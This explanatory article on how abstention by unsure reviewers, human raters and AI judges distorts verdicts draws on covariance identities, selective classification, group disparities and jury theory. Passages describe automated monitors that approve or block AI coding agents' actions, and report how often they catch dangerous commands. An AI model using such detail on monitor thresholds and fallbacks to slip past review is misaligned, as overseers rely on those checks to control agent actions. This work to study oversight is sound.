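# Selection effects when uncertain reviewers of AI systems abstain

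## What abstention means in the review of AI systems

Developers of AI systems rely on reviewers to judge whether a system's answer is correct, whether an action it proposes is safe, or which of two answers is better. Reviewers can be people or AI models, which are called AI judges in this role. A reviewer's definite answer, such as "unsafe" or "A is better than B", is a verdict. Many review schemes also let unsure reviewers abstain, or decline to give a verdict. The remaining verdicts come only from reviewers who were sure enough to answer a given case, so they may not resemble the verdicts that all the reviewers would have given on all the cases. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect. It can make a set of verdicts better or worse, and developers cannot tell which from the verdicts alone.

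### From an answer to a decision

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that is easy to trace through such a scheme. A user asks a chatbot, "How can I get to campus?" Answer A describes two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B briefly recommends one way. The rubric, the list of criteria reviewers apply, has four items: name two travel options, mention cost, select one option, and use at most 12 words. A passes the first two and B passes the last two.

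Suppose a developer sends this pair to a panel of paid raters and AI judges. Each reviewer reads both answers and returns A, B or, if the form allows it, something else. A rule, often a majority vote, combines the replies into one result. If the developer is training a model, the result becomes training data. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the chatbot to score highly with the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this procedure and question whether the choices it collects are preferences at all. If the developer is scoring models, the result counts as a win for one of them on a leaderboard. Verdicts on single answers can also serve as a filter that stops answers judged "toxic" from reaching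 the user.

Evaluators also use human verdicts to check AI judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Several people rate each item, and evaluators reduce the ratings to one "gold label" and measure a judge's quality by how often it agrees with those labels. So if unsure people abstain, they also change the standard used to evaluate AI judges.

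The stakes are more immediate when the verdict decides whether an AI agent may act. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and the network connections it can make. When a task requires a step outside those limits, a separate AI reviewer can approve or deny the step in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this process with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer route, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

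### The forms abstention takes

The rubric for the campus question doesn't determine a winner. It allows most of the weight to go to the first two criteria, in which case A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, or to the last two, in which case B wins by the same margin. A careful reviewer would abstain by answering "undetermined" rather than "equal", because "equal" is a verdict that the two answers are equally good.

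Most forms do not distinguish between judging two outputs equal and being unable to decide between them. In one judge prompt from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge is told to answer D in either case. The version of the widely used Arena-Hard prompt in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) has five labels, including "Tie, relatively the same", but none for indecision. Human voters get similar options. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% of votes on pairs of model answers are ties and 17.0% are "both are bad", so voters pick no winner more than a third of the time. Voters who choose "both are bad" clearly judge the quality of the answers without indicating which is better.

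Reviewers may pick a winner even when they are allowed to abstain. Pan and colleagues gave six AI judges exact criterion results, separate labels for "equal" and "underdetermined", and an explicit ban on inventing weights or counting criteria. Every judge was right on all the pairs where one answer dominated or the two were equal. On the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, where the only permitted reply was an abstention, the judges still picked winners between 9% and 81% of the time. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on almost never did this (2 violations in 9,720 judgments). But in 400 conflicts where the judge had to read the answers itself and the rubric left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, chose a winner 29.8% of the time without declaring the extra assumption it needed. An older model, GPT-4.1, also tended to pick winners in ordinary chatbot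 comparisons. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that it called only 4.25% of single-turn cases ties.

The wording of the abstention option seems to matter too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave AI judges a "cannot assess" option on yes/no criteria and told them to use it rarely. No judge chose it. On graded criteria the option read "Cannot assess / not applicable", and one judge, a classifier-like model called Jev, chose it 28 times in 3,414. The two sets of criteria also differed in other ways, so the wording may not be the only cause.

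A designer can also impose abstention on a judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge always produces a verdict, and the program computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities the model gave to its possible replies. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program discards the verdict. Some thresholds come with a guaranteed error rate. Coarse scoring scales have a similar effect unintentionally, because they produce ties. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of pairs of answers tied. Yet the judge could often identify the better answer in a tied pair. When asked directly about 3,662 tied pairs in which one answer was better by the reference standard, it chose an answer 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

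A verdict can be missing because a person skipped the task or because software failed. A few of the missing verdicts in Rao and Callison-Burch's data are empty replies from one model, and an analyst can't infer from these whether the model was uncertain.

How many reviewers abstain depends partly on the form, and some forms don't let them abstain at all. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) points out that earlier preference datasets had no tie option. If raters who see no difference pick a side at random, a reward model trained on their picks misjudges how much better one answer is than another. Guerdan and colleagues show the same problem in validating AI judges. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must choose one, and people and models make that choice differently. In their test with five commercial models rating toxicity, standard validation selected a judge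 that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for cases where a rater finds both answers reasonable. They suggest adding a "maybe" option. Survey researchers have long known, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount, that a "don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

### One missing vote or no verdict at all

When a single reviewer abstains, the rest of the panel can still decide the case. This is different from the panel as a whole returning no decision, which happens when too few members vote or they split. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combines the votes of nine AI judges by majority. With two possible answers, nine votes cannot tie. With three, the panel deadlocked 3-3-3 or 4-4-1 on 11 of 1,000 items in one dataset and 4 of 1,000 in another. A fixed arithmetic procedure unrelated to the items' content then picked the winner.

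None of those judges abstained. If one had abstained on a two-answer question, eight votes would have remained and a tie would have been possible. If six had abstained, a vote of two to one would have been enough to decide the case, and a results table listing only the panel's decisions would have shown it like any other. Individual reviewers can therefore abstain very often even when the panel always gives an answer.

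### What happens to the missing verdict

The simplest way to handle an abstention is to drop it and count the remaining votes. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters prefer B, 30 prefer A and 30 press "tie". B gets 57% of the vote if ties are dropped, 55% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side, and 40% if ties stay in the total but count for neither side. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties because this gives the best case for detecting a difference between two models. Lee finds that ties cluster in close comparisons and that other ways of counting them shrink the estimated gap. Dropping ties is harmless when measuring which side people with a preference favour, but misleading when estimating how many people would notice the difference.

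Some analysts drop the whole case from the results. *WebDevJudge* (2025), a test of how well AI judges match human preferences about web development, gives results with and without the comparisons that people had called ties. Agreement is substantially higher for every judge without the ties. The judges are the same in both sets of results, so agreement rises because the remaining comparisons are easier, and a deployed judge will still face the ambiguous ones.

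Escalation passes the case to another reviewer, usually a more expensive one, or back to the same reviewer with more evidence. Badshah and colleagues give an unsure judge web search results and have it try again. If it is still unsure, the program flags the case for a human. With a target error rate of 20%, one small judge could answer 7% of a set of factual questions unaided and 82% with search. The experiment did not include human review of the flagged cases, so how people would have judged them is unknown.

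A person at the end of the review chain may do worse than the automated check before them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check reviews the agent's actions, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system falls back to asking the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people in a mock environment may take less care than they would with their own files. Even so, the gap is large enough to undercut the idea that escalation to a human is necessarily safe.

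Last, a default can apply, either "allow", which treats silence as approval, or "block", which treats it as refusal. Suppose the reviewer in OpenAI's illustration had returned nothing on 5% of its 720 cases, which is 36 actions, five times as many as it denied. An "allow" default would let all 36 run unreviewed, and a "block" default would stop all 36, though they would be mostly routine steps. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a system that reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, a session starts with manual approval when the automated check is unavailable to it. Benchmarks also have defaults, usually less visible ones. Rao and Callison-Burch counted an empty reply as "unmet" on yes/no criteria and left it out on graded ones.

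### Terms for measuring abstention

Confidence is the probability that a reviewer assigns, or acts as if it assigns, to its own verdict being right. A judge that puts 0.8 on "unsafe" and 0.2 on "safe" says "unsafe" with 80% confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Of 100 verdicts given with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated reviewer gets 80 right, and one who gets only 60 right is overconfident.

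Coverage is the share of cases, or of possible votes, on which there is a verdict. A judge that answers 600 of 1,000 cases has 60% coverage. Selective accuracy is accuracy on the verdicts given, so if 540 of those 600 are right, it is 90%. Badshah and colleagues work with its complement, the error rate among accepted verdicts,

$$R(t) = \mathbb{E}[W \mid U \le t],$$

where $W$ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, $U$ is the uncertainty score and $t$ the threshold. Selective accuracy is $1 - R(t)$. It means little without the coverage beside it. If the same judge, forced to answer the other 400 cases, would get 220 right, its accuracy on everything is 76%.

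Pan and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind on a dataset of human ratings. When they declared some extra assumptions about how to weigh the criteria, their rule could decide another 2.5% of pairs. It disagreed with the human raters on 3.9% of those pairs, compared with 0.9% of the pairs it could decide before.

A verdict is missing not at random when the reason it is missing is related to what it would have been. A lost internet connection usually isn't such a reason, but Rao and Callison-Burch describe a case where the reason did matter. Five raters each judged 25 chatbot conversations on whether the system could recover from its errors, and 29 of the 125 ratings were "N/A", most with a note that the system had made no error. If those raters had been forced to give a number, they would presumably have given a good one. The published label averages only the numbers, which probably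 come mainly from raters who did see an error. Jev abstained on 17 of the conversations and answered "No" on the other 8, and all 8 answers disagreed with the label.

### Two expectations

Designers who allow abstention mostly expect it to remove noise. A reviewer with no idea answers almost at random, so leaving those answers out should make the count more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, report that one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The expectation holds if confidence tracks accuracy, so that the reviewers who abstain are the ones more likely to be wrong.

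Abstention may also have the opposite effect and leave decisions to overconfident reviewers. Badshah and colleagues themselves warn that an AI judge can be confidently wrong with no outward sign, and a confidence threshold accepts those verdicts while excluding hesitant, correct ones. Among human reviewers, the sure and the unsure may also tend toward different verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters tended to see more harm. The removed raters had not chosen to abstain, however, and inconsistency is only a rough proxy for doubt. It is also unclear whether the remaining raters were closer to the truth, since Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

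## How abstention changes which verdicts are counted

Abstention can remove noise, or it can leave decisions to overconfident reviewers. Which effect occurs depends mainly on the covariance between how often reviewers vote and how often they are right.

### Voting rates and accuracy

Take a panel of $n$ reviewers who judge the same kind of output. Reviewer $i$ votes with probability $q_i$ and, when voting, is right with probability $p_i$. On average the panel casts $\sum_i q_i$ votes, of which $\sum_i q_i p_i$ are right, so the expected share of right votes is

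$$S = \frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

Strictly, this is one expected count divided by another, and in a small panel the average of the share itself can differ a little. Dividing top and bottom by $n$ turns the bottom into the average voting rate, $\text{mean}(q)$, and the top into the average of the products $q_i p_i$. That average equals $\text{mean}(q)\,\text{mean}(p) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,p)$, by the definition of covariance. So

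$$S = \text{mean}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,p)}{\text{mean}(q)}.$$

The first term is the reviewers' average accuracy when each counts equally. The second measures selection among reviewers. It is positive, and abstention helps, when the reviewers who are more likely to vote are also more likely to be right, and it is negative when they are less accurate. If everyone votes equally often, the covariance is zero, and the panel gets fewer votes of the same quality.

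Abstention changes the share of right votes only through differences between reviewers, so a high abstention rate is no evidence of harm or benefit. If every reviewer votes half as often as before, the covariance and the average voting rate both halve, and the share of right votes stays the same.

Survey statisticians have long used nearly the same expression for people who don't answer questionnaires. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit it to Bethlehem (1988). In this expression, the bias in a survey average depends on the covariance between the answer and the person's probability of responding, and on the average of those probabilities. They add that the covariance is hard to estimate because the people who didn't respond left no answers. A developer has a similar problem, with a record of voting rates but knowledge of accuracy only where someone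 has established the right answer. Seeking more responses may not help either. According to *Science and survey management*, an article in a Statistics Canada journal, effort spent on the people easiest to reach can make a sample less representative, because it brings in more people like those who have already replied. Similarly, reminders that work mainly on reviewers who already vote readily would raise coverage but could make the counted verdicts less representative.

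The covariance might be positive because unsure reviewers leave the vote to better-informed ones, or negative because the surest reviewers are the most mistaken. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) gives a negative example, in which the "voters" are repeated answers to exam questions from one small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Of 192,512 answers, 35.4% were right. The model estimated the probability that each answer was right, but among the quarter with the highest estimates, only 32.1% were. Counting only those answers would therefore lower the average accuracy of the votes by about three percentage points. The model is very small and was sampled with a lot of randomness, so larger models may do better.

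### Nine reviewers and an unsafe output

Suppose nine reviewers judge unsafe outputs. Six are careful and right 70% of the time. The other three believed a misleading explanation that came with the output, and they are right 20% of the time. If all nine vote, the careful reviewers cast 4.2 right votes on average and the misled ones cast 0.6, for a total of 4.8 out of 9, or 53%.

When reviewers can abstain, the careful ones find the case difficult and vote 30% of the time, while the misled ones feel sure and vote 90% of the time. On average, the careful reviewers cast 1.8 votes, of which 1.26 are right, and the misled reviewers cast 2.7, of which 0.54 are right. The misled reviewers are a third of the panel but cast 60% of the votes. In total, 1.8 of the 4.5 votes are right, so the share of right votes falls to 40%. In terms of the identity, mean accuracy is still 0.533, the covariance is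 −0.067 and the average voting rate is 0.5, so the selection term is −0.133.

Careful reviewers who answer only when they feel sure should be more accurate on the answers they give, but the panel's share of right votes can still fall. Suppose this selection within a reviewer raises their accuracy from 70% to 90%. Average accuracy across the nine then rises by 13 points. But the gap between the careful and the misled also widens, which makes the covariance more negative, and the covariance now takes away 19 points. The share of right votes is 48%, still under half. Even if the careful reviewers were always right when they voted, the share would reach only 52%, below the 53% that the panel achieved with no abstention.

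This happens because the careful reviewers withheld votes that were mediocre but still far better than the misled reviewers' votes, which stayed in the count. If the careful reviewers are right 70% of the time overall and 90% of the time on the three cases in ten where they vote, they would have been right on about 61% of the rest.

A majority rule makes the damage larger. The table assumes that the reviewers err and abstain independently of one another.

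| Who votes | Share of votes that are right | Majority is right | Tie, or no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 53% | 60% | 0% |
| Careful 30% of the time, misled 90% | 40% | 22% | 17% |
| The same, with the careful right 90% of the time when they vote | 48% | 34% | 21% |
| Careful 90% of the time, misled 30% | 63% | 69% | 12% |

The last row swaps the two voting rates. Reviewers are as accurate as in the second row, but average coverage rises to 70% because the larger group now votes at the higher rate. If every reviewer voted five-sevenths as often, coverage would fall to 50%, and the share of right votes would still be 63%.

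### Chow's rule and the choice of cases

The same identity applies to a single judge working through many cases. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the judge answers case $j$ and $p_j$ the probability that its answer would be right. Selective accuracy then equals overall accuracy plus the covariance of $q_j$ and $p_j$ divided by coverage. With a fixed confidence threshold, $q_j$ is 1 for cases above the threshold and 0 for the rest.

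The selection term is often large and positive. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested a classifier-like model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 85.2% to 97.1% on biology questions and from 63.4% to 78.9% on cybersecurity questions. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use as an upper limit a judge that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. Such a judge makes no errors until coverage exceeds its overall accuracy $a$, after which its selective accuracy is $a$ divided by coverage. At 60% coverage, perfect ranking would have given 100% on both sets of questions. Confidence was informative on the cybersecurity questions, but it fell far short of separating right answers from wrong ones.

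*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classical account of when to abstain, working out the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases for a pattern-recognition system. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one, and $c$ for an abstention, where $c$ is less than one half. If the more likely answer has probability $p$, the average penalty for giving it is $1-p$, so the reviewer should answer when $p$ is greater than $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case $c = 0.2$. Applied to safety review, this means a reviewer should answer "unsafe" if the probability of harm is above 0.8, "safe" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstain. The verdict depends only on which of these ranges the probability falls in, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "unsafe".

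Real reviewers can only estimate the probabilities. If the probabilities were exact, every accepted verdict would have at least an 80% chance of being right, and a stricter threshold could only improve accuracy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Estimates can also be right on average but badly wrong for one kind of case. A stricter threshold then improves average accuracy but may make verdicts on that kind of case less accurate.

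### When a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that this happens in practice. They chose five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. For example, most blond people in a collection of celebrity photos are women, so a model can learn to use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. They trained standard models, divided the test cases into groups by right answer and cue, and tracked each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything. In the celebrity photos it was blond men, who made up 1,387 of 162,770 training examples.

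| Dataset | Judgment | Misleading cue | Worst-group accuracy as abstention increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land behind the bird | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Does the X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
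| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, however, the more confident the model was about a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI every group gained, but unequally. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. Such differences between groups can matter more than the average. In the X-ray data, a model that looks for chest tubes fails on patients who have fluid around the lung but no tube. Because doctors commonly treat the fluid with a tube, these are the patients who may still need a diagnosis.

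To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin. Its size is the model's confidence, on a scale where a 50% probability counts as zero, and its sign is positive if the verdict is right and negative if it is wrong. They use half the log-odds, so a right verdict at 90% probability has a margin of about 1.1 and a wrong one at 90% has a margin of −1.1. With a threshold $\tau$, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. What remains is a tail of right verdicts on one side and a tail of wrong verdicts on the other. If $F(x)$ is the share of cases with a margin of at most $x$, the right tail holds $1-F(\tau)$ of the cases and the wrong tail $F(-\tau)$, so selective accuracy is

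$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 69% of all cases. With a threshold of $\tau = 1$, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%, it answers 31% of cases correctly and 7% incorrectly, so its accuracy on the cases it answers is 82%. Now suppose the mean is −0.5, as for a group on which the misleading cue usually causes errors. The model is right on 31% of all cases. With the same threshold, it answers 7% correctly and 31% incorrectly, so its accuracy on the cases it answers is only 18%.

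Jones and colleagues proved this for a wide family of distributions. If the margins are symmetric around their mean and "left-log-concave", a higher threshold always raises accuracy when accuracy starts at one half or more, and always lowers it when it starts below. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of $F$ is concave to the left of the mean, so the tail shrinks by at least as large a proportion with each step outward as with the step before. Bell curves have this property, and so do symmetric mixtures of two bell curves. When accuracy starts above one half, the wrong verdicts are further out in their tail than the right ones are in theirs, so each increase in the threshold removes a larger proportion of the wrong verdicts. When accuracy starts below one half, each increase removes a larger proportion of the right ones. If overall accuracy is above 50% but a group's accuracy is below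 50%, raising the threshold can therefore increase overall accuracy while reducing the group's.

Abstention can lower a group's accuracy even when it starts above 50%, if the distribution is lopsided. In Waterbirds and the X-ray data, the worst group began above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose at first and later fell. Language models can fail more severely. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, asked 20 models to answer 524 questions and then to say whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. For most models, accuracy rose as coverage fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 92.7% on all the questions to 98.7% on the 30% it was surest of. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all the questions, but it kept only 18.1% of its answers, and a quarter of those were right.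 Of the answers it withdrew, 98.6% were right. This near-complete reversal may reflect how the model handled the keep-or-withdraw question more than any real belief, and Cacioli cautions that the results are specific to these questions. Whatever the cause, a review scheme that relied on these replies would discard most of the good verdicts.

Confidence that is almost unrelated to correctness is probably the more common problem. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) had 13 models judge their own answers on four datasets. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, the models were more confident when they were wrong, but on average their confidence was only 0.005 higher for right judgments than for wrong ones. When the covariance between confidence and correctness is that close to zero, abstention reduces coverage with almost no gain in accuracy.

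### Why weaker groups gain less

Even when abstention helps every group, it may help the weaker ones less than random selection that ignores the groups would. Jones and colleagues tested this with what they call a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, the reference gives as many right and wrong verdicts as the model did, but draws them at random from all the model's right and wrong verdicts, regardless of group. Its average accuracy is therefore identical to the model's. The real models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

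Beating the reference is difficult because each group first loses the cases on which the model was almost undecided as the threshold moves away from zero. To match the reference, the worst group must have enough of those cases compared with the other groups, and the number it needs grows with the gap in error rates. If the worst group has 35% errors and the others have 5%, the worst group needs at least seven times the density of near-undecided cases. A model that follows a misleading cue tends to make confident errors instead. Jones and colleagues also proved that if two groups have log-concave margin distributions of the same shape, with one shifted towards error, the weaker group does no better than the reference at any threshold. Their X-ray data roughly fit those conditions.

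Their remedy is to equalise accuracy before allowing abstention. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group counts for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Models trained this way had much more similar accuracy across groups, and more similar margin distributions. When these models abstained, worst-group accuracy rose at about the same rate as the reference, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

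The method needs a group label for every training example, so someone must already know which cue is misleading and have marked it in the data. A developer whose AI judge has unknown biases would find this hard to do. Wrong reference labels can also distort evaluation. On MultiNLI, two groups still appeared to lose accuracy at very low coverage, so Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples. Seventeen had the wrong reference label, so most of the apparent errors may not have been the model's.

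### From unequal accuracy to unequal coverage

Jones and colleagues left open how to weigh the fact that some groups receive fewer verdicts than others. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 addresses that question with newer models. The original finding holds up in part. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions and had not been trained on the bird photos in Waterbirds. On that dataset, with confidence measured as the difference between the two highest class scores, worst-group error was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six set-ups. In one of those five, it was 28.1%, against 22.7% for the reference. On NICO++, a set of everyday objects photographed in six kinds of surroundings, they found no clear excess.

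Sahoo and colleagues also found that coverage depends heavily on how a designer measures confidence. At a target of 80% coverage on Waterbirds, the least-covered group fell 13 to 22 points short of overall coverage. Pasting the same bird onto a different background changed the model's confidence, so the threshold partly selected for images in which the bird matched the scenery. Using the highest class score alone reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by about two points. On NICO++, the same change raised error in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points. They also compared this alternative score with adding random noise to a confidence score, a check that seems worth adopting elsewhere. Noise also evens out coverage, because it is unrelated to group, but it lowers accuracy. For one of the three models on NICO++, the alternative score did no better than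 noise.

The share of a language model's answers that is accepted, called coverage, can differ greatly between groups even when the accepted answers are nearly all correct. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 short requests in 51 languages to three commercial models, which had to pick the user's intent from 59 options. A program accepted answers given with at least 90% probability and passed the rest to a person. Asked for the time in English, one model, gpt-6-luna, chose the right option with a probability of 0.98. It chose the same option with a probability of 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so both answers went to a person. Overall, the program accepted 59% of this model's answers in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Error among accepted answers never exceeded 8.2% in any language or model, so a developer who monitored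 only the accuracy of those answers would have seen little wrong.

Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the difference. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, the program still accepted the English version 8.6 to 11.7 points more often, on average. Even when Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language to the same target of 5% errors, English led the average of the other languages by 17 to 19 points. The models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better in English, and a new threshold cannot change that. As Rabanser and Papernot point out, rescaling confidence without reordering the cases rarely changes which ones a judge answers at a given coverage. Improving the selection requires a score that orders the cases differently. Translating the requests into English did this to some extent, cutting the gap at the 0.9 threshold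 to about one point, although English stayed ahead at the 5% error target.

Coverage doesn't always differ between groups, and a difference isn't always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will perform and set them to abstain on 20% of cases. Abstention ranged only from 19% to 22% across gender groups. It ranged from 15% to 18% for the younger school years and from 22% to 29% for the older ones, which the study attributes to harder material. The covariance identity doesn't distinguish between a group that is harder to judge and one for which the model is merely less confident. Comparing cases that the model gets right in both groups, as Yao and colleagues did, partly separates the two.

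### Refusals

Language models also decline cases for reasons other than doubt. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) studied models that infer race from names, a common step in research on group differences. It used North Carolina voters, whose records include self-reported race. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool, but it labelled only 50.5% of them. An older tool, pyethnicity, labelled everyone with 78.5% accuracy. Haiku's apparent lead came entirely from its choice of cases, since pyethnicity was right about 90.0% of the voters Haiku had labelled and 94.1% of the half of voters it was itself most confident about.

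Some labels were missing because the model answered "Unknown", and others because it refused to answer. Adding the voter's county to the request gave the model more information but reduced coverage from 54% to 31%, apparently because the request now looked more like a question about an identifiable person. With one wording of the request, the model refused for 99% of names. A designer who treats every abstention as a sign of low confidence would misread many of them.

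The choice of cases also distorted conclusions drawn from the labels. Haiku labelled only a quarter of the Black voters, and its labels put the Black share of the sample at 9.7%, when it was 25%. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated that gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues knew every voter's true race, so they recalculated the gap using the true race of the voters Haiku had labelled. This removed the labelling mistakes and left only the effect of selection, which accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were older than average, so leaving them out widened the gap. Similarly, if an AI judge skips difficult conversations and those come mostly from one group of users, an estimate of how often a chatbot fails that group can be wrong even if every verdict is right.

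### Guarantees for the average case

An error guarantee doesn't remove the problem if it covers only the average case. A designer can use test data to choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts within a set limit, as long as new cases resemble the test data. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, changed the mix of easy and hard questions after setting such a threshold, and the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. The audit on hazardous-knowledge questions points to the same weakness. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, the error rate was 3.9% on the biology questions and 38.1% on a set about scientific literature, though the second figure is based on only 21 answers.

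Salem and colleagues address this by setting a separate threshold for each subject and difficulty level, and using a broader group's threshold when a narrow group has too little data. For two of three language models on a set of school science questions, this eliminated the violations in 500 trials but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 points compared with a single threshold. On a harder set of questions, one of those two models abstained on every question. The result also depended on choosing the right groups. When they left difficulty out of the group definitions, violations on the science questions returned to 11%, the same rate as with a single threshold.

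## Jury theory: when the unsure should leave the vote to others

The best reason to expect more accurate reviewers to vote more often comes from jury theory, the mathematical study of how groups find a right answer by voting. In its models, people who share a goal and know how well informed they are will abstain when their votes would make the group's decision worse, without anyone telling them to.

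### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theory began in 1785 with a theorem by the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, lists the assumptions of the classical version. There are two options, one of them right, and every voter picks one. All voters have the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and they make their errors independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the more people vote, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With nine voters who are each right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 10%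 of the time.

Later work relaxed some of this. Karge credits Owen and colleagues (1989) with showing that voters can differ in accuracy, as long as their average is above one half. But when voters differ, an extra vote doesn't always help. Suppose a panel has one reviewer who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 65% of the time, which is still better than a coin toss. If only the first reviewer votes, the panel is right 90% of the time. If all three vote, it is right 83% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the stronger one.

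### The swing voter's curse

The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that uninformed voters can have good reason to abstain even when voting costs nothing. They pointed to the 1994 Illinois election, in which almost a million people voted for governor but skipped a constitutional amendment listed first on the same ballot. These people were already in the voting booth, so the effort of getting to the polls can't explain why they skipped it. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) recounts the argument and proves a version for small groups.

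In their set-up, seven voters choose between A and B. The two options are equally likely to be right, and every voter wants the right one to win. Each voter has a one-in-four chance of learning the answer for certain and otherwise learns nothing. A coin toss settles ties.

Suppose an uninformed voter is thinking of voting for A, while the other uninformed voters abstain. This vote can change the outcome in only two situations:

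- Nobody else is informed, so nobody else votes. The vote for A then decides the matter, and it is right half the time. The coin toss it replaces would have done just as well.
- Exactly one other person is informed, and that person has voted for B. The vote for A turns a certain right decision into a tie, which the coin gets wrong half the time.

In every other case, the informed voters have already decided the outcome. An uninformed vote therefore doesn't help in the first situation and does harm in the second. With these numbers, one such vote lowers the group's chance of being right from 91% to 82%.

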